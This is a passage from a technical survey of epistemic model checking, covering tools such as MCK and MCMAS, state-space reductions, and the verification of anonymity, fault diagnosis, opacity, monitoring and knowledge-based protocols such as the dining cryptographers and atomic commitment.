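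The bounded algorithm by Luo, Su and colleagues can report false counterexamples under the clock view (clk). It assumed that loops no longer than the number of model states, $|S|$, were enough. But a valid loop must also return to the same set of possible states, so Huang and van der Meyden expect that the search must allow lengths on the order of $2^{|S|}$.

VerICS also applies bounded model checking to systems with continuous time. Clocks have real values, but only their integer parts and the order of their fractional parts matter, and only up to some maximum value, so there are finitely many cases. Agents in these models have no memory, so this does not conflict with the result that detecting secrets in continuous time is undecidable.

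### Counterexamples with branches

An ordinary temporal model checker usually prints a counterexample as a single path. Busard and Pecheur use a guessing game to show why a single path is not enough for knowledge. Alice picks a number between 10 and 100, and Bob may ask three times whether it is divisible by some number. The requirement is that Bob eventually know whether Alice's number is prime.

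In their counterexample, the number is 19. Bob asks about 2, 3 and 5, and Alice says no each time. To explain why Bob still doesn't know whether the number is prime, the counterexample must also show a non-prime number that would have led to the same answers, such as 49. Every state of the main path therefore branches to two states that Bob cannot distinguish from the current one, one with a prime number and one with a non-prime number. From each of these two states, a further branch leads back to an initial state to show that the state is reachable.

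Busard and Pecheur extended NuSMV to generate such trees and wrote a graphical program for browsing them. Each state carries the parts of the formula that it helps to explain. In the worst case, a tree's size is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the length of the formula, so users can limit how much of the tree the tool generates.

Some violations are hard to explain even with a tree. If an attacker learns a secret, a full explanation has to cover all the states that the attacker considers possible, and there may be millions. For formulas that concern all paths or all indistinguishable states, the tool marks the state with the formula and adds no branches.

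### The main tools

The table compares four tools as their developers and other researchers described them between 2007 and 2015.

| Tool | Views | Formulas | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCK | obs, clk, spr, apr | CTL\*K with common knowledge under obs, restricted formulas under the other views | decision diagrams |
| MCMAS | obs | CTLK with common and distributed knowledge, formulas about strategies | decision diagrams |
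| MCTK | obs | CTL\*K | decision diagrams |
| VerICS | obs | existential CTLK with or without continuous time, full CTLK with some past operators | SAT solver |

MCK is best suited to problems where what agents remember matters. MCMAS is more convenient for describing agents with actions and protocols, and it can generate counterexamples. VerICS takes a network of communicating automata as input. MCK and MCMAS are still relevant. The 2025 study of consensus protocols mentioned earlier used MCK, and He and colleagues chose their way of describing programs partly because it suits tools like MCMAS.

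Published figures on model size are mostly rough and old. In 2015, Lomuscio and Penczek put the practical limit for MCMAS at around $10^{12}$ reachable states out of more than $10^{30}$ possible ones. For VerICS they gave a range from $10^6$ to $10^{50}$ states, with paths of about 10 to 40 steps. Because a bounded search covers only short paths, these figures do not show that VerICS can handle larger systems than MCMAS. Neither tool's figures include running times or hardware details.

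The number of possible states can be especially misleading. In the dining cryptographers protocol, a group finds out whether one of its members has paid for dinner without learning who. Lomuscio and Penczek reported in 2007 that tools could check this protocol for eight or more cryptographers and about $10^{36}$ states. But with eight cryptographers, there are only $2^8 \cdot 9 = 2{,}304$ combinations of coin tosses and payers, and these determine everything that follows, so most of the $10^{36}$ states are presumably unreachable.

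The bounded-recall experiments with MCMAS showed that even the number of reachable states is a poor predictor of running time. Huang and van der Meyden left performance results out of their account of MCK, partly because performance depends heavily on the application.

### Making the model smaller

Partial-order reduction relies on the fact that independent actions can happen in any order. If two trains on different tracks each move once, it usually makes no difference which moves first, so a model checker can explore one order and skip the other. The formula must not contain $X$, which could distinguish the two orders. If the formula mentions agents' knowledge, then whenever the algorithm explores only some of the possible actions in a state, those actions must also leave these agents' local states unchanged.

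Lomuscio and Penczek report tests with a prototype based on MCMAS. In one example, $n$ trains share a tunnel, and a train in the tunnel must know that no other train is there. The full model has more than $2^{n+1}$ states, while the reduced one has $3 + 4(n-1)$. With ten trains, the reduced model has 39 states instead of more than 2,048. For the dining cryptographers and a cache-coherence protocol, the reduction saved almost nothing for CTLK formulas but much more for LTLK formulas. To preserve branching-time properties, the algorithm may skip actions in a state only if it can follow a single action there. LTLK does not need this condition.

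Symmetry reduction treats states as equivalent if they differ only in which of several identical components does what. In the tunnel example, we can exchange any two trains other than train 1 without affecting whether train 1 knows that the tunnel is otherwise empty. Suppose there are ten trains, each away, waiting or in the tunnel, and train 1 is waiting. There are $9 \cdot 70 = 630$ states in which one of the other nine is in the tunnel, four are waiting and four are away, and the reduction merges them into one. It is less effective if the formula mentions many agents individually, because we can no longer exchange them freely.

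Abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one that leaves out details and often allows additional runs. As explained earlier, additional runs are safe for LTL requirements but not for secrecy. They can only make it harder for an agent to know something, so they are also safe for requirements such as $G(p \rightarrow K_1 p)$, provided that states which look the same to an agent still do after the abstraction. For a secrecy check, every run of the smaller model must also correspond to a real one that looks the same to the attacker.

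## What has been verified: protocols, diagnosis, secrecy and knowledge-based programs

Researchers have applied epistemic model checkers to security protocols, fault diagnosis, cache hardware and games. The best-known test case is the dining cryptographers protocol, in which a group must find out whether one of its members paid for dinner without the others learning who it was.

### Anonymity

David Chaum introduced the protocol with a story. Three cryptographers hear that someone has already paid for their dinner, either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to know whether it was the NSA, but if one of them paid, the other two should not find out who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid announces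 the opposite.

An odd number of "different" announcements means that a cryptographer paid. To see why, write 1 for "heads", "paid" and "different", and 0 for their opposites. If $\oplus$ is addition with $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, cryptographer $i$ announces

$$\text{say}_i = \text{paid}_i \oplus \text{left}_i \oplus \text{right}_i.$$

Each coin occurs in two announcements. When we add all three announcements, the coins therefore cancel and only $\text{paid}_1 \oplus \text{paid}_2 \oplus \text{paid}_3$ remains.

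van der Meyden and Su (2004), in *Symbolic Model Checking the Knowledge of the Dining Cryptographers*, verified this protocol automatically. After the announcements, the following must hold for cryptographer 1, and likewise for the others:

$$\neg\text{paid}_1 \rightarrow K_1\,\text{nsa} \;\vee\; \big(K_1(\text{paid}_2 \vee \text{paid}_3) \wedge \neg K_1\,\text{paid}_2 \wedge \neg K_1\,\text{paid}_3\big).$$

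The formula holds. If cryptographer 2 paid, there is another possible run in which cryptographer 3 paid and the coin between them landed the other way up. Changing the payer and changing the coin each reverse the announcements of 2 and 3, so the announcements stay the same and cryptographer 1 observes the same thing in both runs.

The check used synchronous perfect recall (spr), so the protocol protects the payer even from someone who remembers everything. The algorithm used decision diagrams and handled formulas about one agent's knowledge. Van der Meyden and Su argued that earlier model checkers for security protocols could not verify this protocol because its security is information-theoretic, which means it depends on which runs an observer can rule out rather than on how hard a cipher is to break.

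Van der Meyden reports the run times in the lecture slides *Applications to Security*. Checking the protocol with five cryptographers took 26.8 seconds with a fixed order of variables and 6.9 seconds with "sifting", a heuristic that looks for a better order. With sifting, checking it with twenty cryptographers, the largest number tried, took 519 seconds. Van der Meyden also notes that a cryptographer's observations are very predictable, because each variable they see changes at most once, at a known step. The last observation therefore contains almost everything the cryptographer has learned, so perfect recall adds little in this protocol.

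The result assumes that everyone follows the protocol and that at most one person paid. It also covers only what each cryptographer knows individually. If cryptographers 1 and 3 shared what they saw, they would know all three coins and could tell whether 2 had paid. The formula does not rule this out, but a requirement about distributed knowledge would.

### Leaving out irrelevant variables

Twelve years later, the general algorithm for perfect recall in the model checker MCK still needed 2,775 seconds to check the protocol with twelve cryptographers. In *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence*, van der Meyden (2016) reduced this to 0.05 seconds and checked the protocol with a hundred cryptographers in 9.69 seconds. Before the check, the improved tool uses the program to compute which variables depend on which, and removes those that cannot affect whether the formula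 holds.

The one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with its own random key bit, is a simple example. To check that an eavesdropper does not learn the first bit, the tool can ignore the other bits, because they are independent of it. The final computation is then the same for messages of any length.

The table gives the largest instances for which van der Meyden published run times both with and without this improvement. In oblivious transfer, Alice has two messages, and Bob must receive the one he chooses without learning the other or revealing his choice to Alice.

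| Requirement | Size | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dining cryptographers: nobody else learns who paid | 12 people | 2,775 | 0.05 |
| One-time pad: an eavesdropper does not learn the first bit | 40 bits | 750 | 0.07 |
| Oblivious transfer: Bob does not learn the first bit of the other message | 20 bits | 149 | 1.09 |
| Oblivious transfer: Bob does not learn any bit of the other message | 20 bits | 184 | 342 |
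| Delayed message: Alice knows that Bob knows, and so on for five levels, that it has arrived | delay of up to 17 steps | 1,598 | 0.27 |

The speedup depends on the formula. If the formula mentions every bit of a message, the tool can remove few variables, and the extra analysis may take more time than it saves. van der Meyden deliberately chose some examples in which the method works well, and each reported time is the best of three runs.

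Chaum also proposed a longer protocol for sending messages anonymously, in which participants repeat the basic protocol, first to book time slots and then to transmit in them. Without the improvement, checking this protocol took 96 seconds for four participants and more than two hours for five. The improvement allowed eight participants to be checked in 155 seconds, though nine still took more than two hours. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010) simplify the models of such protocols in another way. They prove that their abstraction preserves a large class of requirements, including some about what agents know about one another's knowledge.

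### Diagnosis

Suppose that $f$ is true at the moment of a fault, and that an observer $a$ cannot see $f$ directly. The requirement that the observer come to know within $D$ steps that a fault occurred is

$$G\big(f \rightarrow F_{[0,D]}\, K_a\, \mathit{Once}\, f\big).$$

Engineers usually ask instead whether they can build an alarm that uses only the observations so far, never goes off before a fault, and is on from $D$ steps after any fault. Bollig and colleagues prove that under spr such an alarm exists exactly when the formula holds. If the formula holds, the alarm can be on whenever $K_a\,\mathit{Once}\,f$ is true. It never goes off before a fault, because an agent can know only what is true. Conversely, suppose a correct alarm exists. It is on $D$ steps after a fault, and any other run with the same observations would also set it off, so a fault must have occurred in that run too. The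 observer therefore knows that a fault has occurred.

Bollig and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with three systems small enough to check by hand. The observer sees the facts $p$ and $r$ but not $f$. Each system has one fault-free run, on which $p$ is true and $r$ is false at every step. A fault can happen at any time.

| System | What the observer sees on a run with a fault | Diagnosis |
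|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | $p$ at every step | impossible |
| $M_2$ | $p$ at every step except the moment of the fault | immediate ($D = 0$) |
| $M_3$ | $p$ until some time after the fault, then $r$ forever | certain, but with no fixed $D$ |

In $M_1$, runs with and without a fault look the same to the observer forever. In $M_2$, the observer notices that $p$ is missing for one step, which never happens without a fault. In $M_3$, the observer learns of the fault when $r$ appears, but for any $D$ there is a run on which $r$ takes more than $D$ steps to appear. $M_3$ therefore satisfies only the requirement without a deadline, $G(f \rightarrow F K_a\,\mathit{Once}\,f)$, and only because a fairness condition excludes runs on which $r$ never follows the fault.

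In $M_2$, as in the lamp example, the alarm needs memory. Under the observational view (obs), the formula with $D = 0$ still holds, but the observer forgets the fault one step later, so an alarm based on its knowledge would switch off.

An observer may also need to know, as long as there has been no fault, that none occurred $D$ or more steps ago. Bollig and colleagues write this requirement as a separate formula, but under spr it holds for exactly the same values of $D$ as the first formula. Both fail exactly when a fault-free history looks the same to the observer as one with a fault at least $D$ steps back. In $M_3$, therefore, the observer eventually learns of every fault, but it can never rule out an old one while it sees $p$.

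General checks of this kind can take exponential memory, as explained earlier for formulas with past operators.

### Opacity

Opacity is the opposite aim. If $s$ is true when a secret event happens, the requirement that the observer never know the secret is

$$G\,\neg K_a\, \mathit{Once}\, s.$$

The observer may still find out that the secret event has not happened. If we treat the fault as the secret, $M_1$ satisfies this requirement, while $M_2$ and $M_3$ do not.

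A system can also fail both requirements. In the lamp machine with the silent fault, agent 1 learns of a fault if the lamp turns red but never learns of a silent one, so the machine neither reliably detects faults nor hides them.

Secrets can leak even when nobody has permission to read them. Koleini, Ritter and Ryan's example is a website for reviewing conference papers. The site shows how many papers each reviewer has. Alice, an author, can also open Bob's list of papers, from which the site hides any that she wrote. If Bob has five papers and Alice sees only four, she knows that he is reviewing hers. For an author $a$, a reviewer $b$ and a paper $x$ by $a$, the site should satisfy

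$$AG\big(\text{reviews}(b,x) \rightarrow \neg K_a\,\text{reviews}(b,x)\big).$$

Koleini and colleagues point out that earlier tools for access policies miss such leaks because they check only what an agent can read, not what it can infer. They check their models with MCMAS, which uses the observational view. A "yes" therefore covers an author who reasons from what the site shows now, but not one who compares today's lists with yesterday's, unless the modeller stores the old lists in the author's local state.

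### Monitoring a running system

The requirements for diagnosis and opacity concern all runs, so a model checker can test them before deployment. A monitor observes one run as it happens and gives a verdict on a requirement $\varphi$. Bollig defines the verdict by what the monitor knows. The verdict is "true" if $\varphi$ holds on every run of the model that fits the observations so far, "false" if $\varphi$ fails on every such run, and "unknown" otherwise.

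In Bollig's example, the system repeats $p$ for some time, produces either $r$ or an error $e$ once, and then repeats $p$ forever. The monitor sees every event, and the requirement is that $e$ never occurs. While the monitor has seen only $p$, the verdict is "unknown", because either event may still come. The verdict becomes "false" after $e$ and "true" after $r$, since the model allows no error after $r$. Without a model, no finite observation could justify "true", because an error could still come later.

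A monitor needs much less computation than a model checker because it updates only the record for the observations it actually makes, while a model checker must consider all possible observations. Impossible runs in the model can keep the monitor's verdict at "unknown" for too long, but they cannot make it wrong. If the model omits possible runs, the monitor may give a definite verdict that is false.

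### Programs that act on knowledge

A diagnoser sounds an alarm when it knows of a fault. Knowledge-based programs, proposed by Halpern and Fagin, extend this to any action through instructions such as "if $K_i\varphi$, do $\alpha$". For example, a sender might have the instruction "if you do not know that the message has arrived, send it again". The instruction gives the reason for resending but doesn't specify how the sender learns whether the message has arrived, so the same program can apply to networks with different kinds of failure.

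A computer cannot execute a knowledge-based program directly, because its definition is circular. What an agent knows depends on which runs are possible, but those runs depend on what the agents do, which depends on what they know.

To avoid the circularity, researchers treat the program as a specification. An implementation replaces each knowledge test with an ordinary condition on what the agent can observe. The two must be equivalent in the system that the resulting program generates. Under perfect recall, the condition may also refer to earlier observations.

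There may be no implementation, or more than one. Suppose that an agent has one chance to switch on a lamp, and nobody else can. Consider two programs:

- **"If you know that the lamp will stay off, switch it on."** If the agent always switches the lamp on, it does not know that the lamp will stay off, so it should not have acted. If it never does, it knows that the lamp will stay off, so it should have acted. No implementation exists.
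- **"If you know that the lamp will come on, switch it on."** Always switching it on is consistent, and so is never doing so. There are two implementations.

Both tests concern the future. If the tests contain no temporal operators and the agents know the time, all implementations of a program behave the same way, because what the agents know at time $k$ depends only on the states possible at time $k$, and these depend only on what the agents did earlier.

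### Atomic commitment

Before there was a tool for finding implementations, users had to guess a condition for each knowledge test and use a model checker to check whether the two were equivalent. If not, they used the counterexample to improve the guess. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* used this method for anonymous broadcast, and *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine faults* (Al-Bataineh, 2017) applied it to distributed databases.

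When a transaction involves several databases, they must either all commit it or all abort it. In the two-phase commit protocol, a coordinator asks the participants to vote. If everyone votes yes, including the coordinator, it announces a decision to commit. Otherwise it announces a decision to abort. In Al-Bataineh's model, messages always arrive, but the coordinator may be "Byzantine", meaning that it can announce the wrong decision or tell different participants different things.

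Al-Bataineh used MCK with spr, because the aim was to find out what agents could achieve by making the best use of their information. The checks covered systems of two to five agents, and the paper reports no run times. One requirement was that every participant detect cheating by a suitable time $n$:

$$X^n\big(\text{cheating} \rightarrow K_i\,\text{cheating}\big).$$

The requirement fails. On its own, a participant knows that the coordinator is cheating only if the participant voted no and is then told to commit. A participant that voted yes cannot tell, because someone else may have voted no. If the model lets participants compare their votes and the decisions they received, they can detect contradictory announcements. They still cannot detect cheating when they all vote yes and the coordinator tells them all the same wrong decision, because they don't know how the coordinator voted.

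In this program, participants follow the coordinator unless they know it is cheating. A more cautious program would have participants commit only if they knew the coordinator was honest, but then no transaction would ever go through. The chosen program ensures that everyone eventually decides, but not that they all make the same decision.

The analysis also showed that the coordinator can stop earlier than expected. It may stop once it knows that every participant knows the decision. The obvious sign that a participant knows is an acknowledgement, and MCK's counterexamples led to a second sign, a no vote. A participant that votes no already knows that the right decision is to abort, so the coordinator need not wait for its acknowledgement. The shortest run takes one round of communication, presumably when every participant votes no, and the longest takes three.

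The formula is weaker than this explanation, however. Al-Bataineh writes "participant $i$ knows the decision" as

$$K_i(\text{decision} = \text{commit} \;\vee\; \text{decision} = \text{abort}),$$

which means only that the participant knows that there is a decision. To know which one it is, the participant would have to satisfy $K_i(\text{decision} = \text{commit}) \vee K_i(\text{decision} = \text{abort})$. A participant that votes no cannot know this from its vote alone, since a cheating coordinator may decide to commit anyway.

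### Synthesis

Huang and van der Meyden extended MCK so that it finds the conditions itself. Their method handles programs of fixed length, without loops, whose tests contain no temporal operators. Under the clock view (clk), it works forward through time:

1. Start with the set of possible initial states.
2. Evaluate each knowledge test for the current step in this set. The result depends only on what the agent observes, so the tool can turn it into an ordinary condition on the agent's variables.
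3. Run the program for one step with these conditions in place of the tests. This gives the set of states possible at the next time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the program ends.

Each condition depends only on earlier steps, for which the tool has already found the conditions, so there is no circularity. For perfect recall, the tool first adds variables that store each agent's past observations and then uses the same procedure.

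The muddy children puzzle with only Alice and Bob shows how this works. Each child's program is "if you know whether you are muddy, say yes, otherwise say no". After the father's announcement, three states are possible: both children are muddy, only Alice is, or only Bob is. At the first question, a child knows the answer exactly when the other child is clean, so the tool replaces the knowledge test with "the other child is clean". When it runs this step, both children say no if both are muddy, and otherwise only the muddy child says yes. By the second question, each state has produced a different pair of answers, so both children know whether they are muddy and the tool replaces the test with "true".

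Huang and van der Meyden compared their tool with DEMO, a model checker that solves a closely related problem by listing the states one by one. The times are in seconds:

| Children | DEMO | MCK, clk | MCK, spr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 71 | 2.0 | 13 |
| 8 | 9,995 | 9.1 | 96 |
| 10 | not attempted | 57 | 1,240 |

With nine children, DEMO did not finish in ten hours. The children behave identically in both MCK versions, but only because the clock version lets them see one another's foreheads and previous answers throughout, so the modellers in effect chose by hand what the children would need to remember.

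The second example shows more clearly how much perfect recall slows synthesis. Agents in a ring can crash at any time, and the leader is the agent with the highest number that has not yet crashed. News of a crash takes several steps to travel round the ring, so an agent cannot always know who the leader is. Each agent therefore keeps track of the highest-numbered agent that may still be the leader, and tells its neighbour. With three agents, MCK synthesised a ten-step program in 36 seconds under clk. Under spr, an eight-step program took more than seven hours, and synthesis of a nine-step program did not finish within ten hours.

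Perfect recall brought no benefit here. Huang and van der Meyden confirmed that, with three agents, an agent can conclude from the same condition that agent 3 is no longer the leader, with or without perfect recall. The agent already stores its latest estimate in a variable, so it does not need the rest of its history.

### Finding protocols that decide too late

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* applies these methods to published algorithms for Byzantine agreement. In this problem, several agents, some faulty, each start with a preferred value, and the working agents must agree on one of these values. In the simultaneous version, they must also decide in the same round.

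Earlier theoretical work showed that agents can do this as soon as the working agents have common knowledge that some agent initially preferred a particular value. The definition needs a small change because an agent may not know whether it is faulty itself. If $N$ is the set of working agents, the study replaces $K_i\varphi$ with

$$K_i(i \in N \rightarrow \varphi),$$

which means that agent $i$ knows that $\varphi$ holds if $i$ is working properly. The rest of the definition of common knowledge stays the same.

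Most theoretical analyses assume that agents send one another everything they know, which quickly makes the messages too large for practical use. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* instead fixes what a protocol's agents send and store, and examines whether the agents decide as early as that information allows. The models cover agents that crash and agents that fail to send some of their messages.

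Several published protocols turned out to decide later than necessary. For small systems, MCK also synthesised versions that decide as early as possible. This is a stronger use of epistemic model checking than confirming that a known protocol works, because it revealed information that the agents already had and the designers had overlooked. The study describes the better protocols informally and does not prove that they are optimal for every number of agents.

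### Small instances and hand-written models

Extending such results to larger systems requires separate proofs. Al-Bataineh conjectures that the conditions found for two to five agents work for any number, but a model checker cannot establish this by testing one size after another.

Other verification tools are also often limited to small instances. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of formal verification for consensus protocols, finds that tools that list states explicitly often stop at four nodes. Bounded model checking reaches 8 to 11 processes with SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to handle arithmetic and other data. One counterexample in a small instance is enough to reveal a flaw, but a check that finds none is weaker evidence, because a larger system may behave differently.

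All these studies also depend on people to write the models and specify the possible failures. In the atomic commitment study, MCK found no situation in which the coordinator had to resend its decision. This follows from the assumptions that messages always arrive and that a cheating coordinator does not try to delay the protocol. If messages could get lost, a participant might never receive the decision, and the coordinator would need an acknowledgement from every participant that had voted yes.
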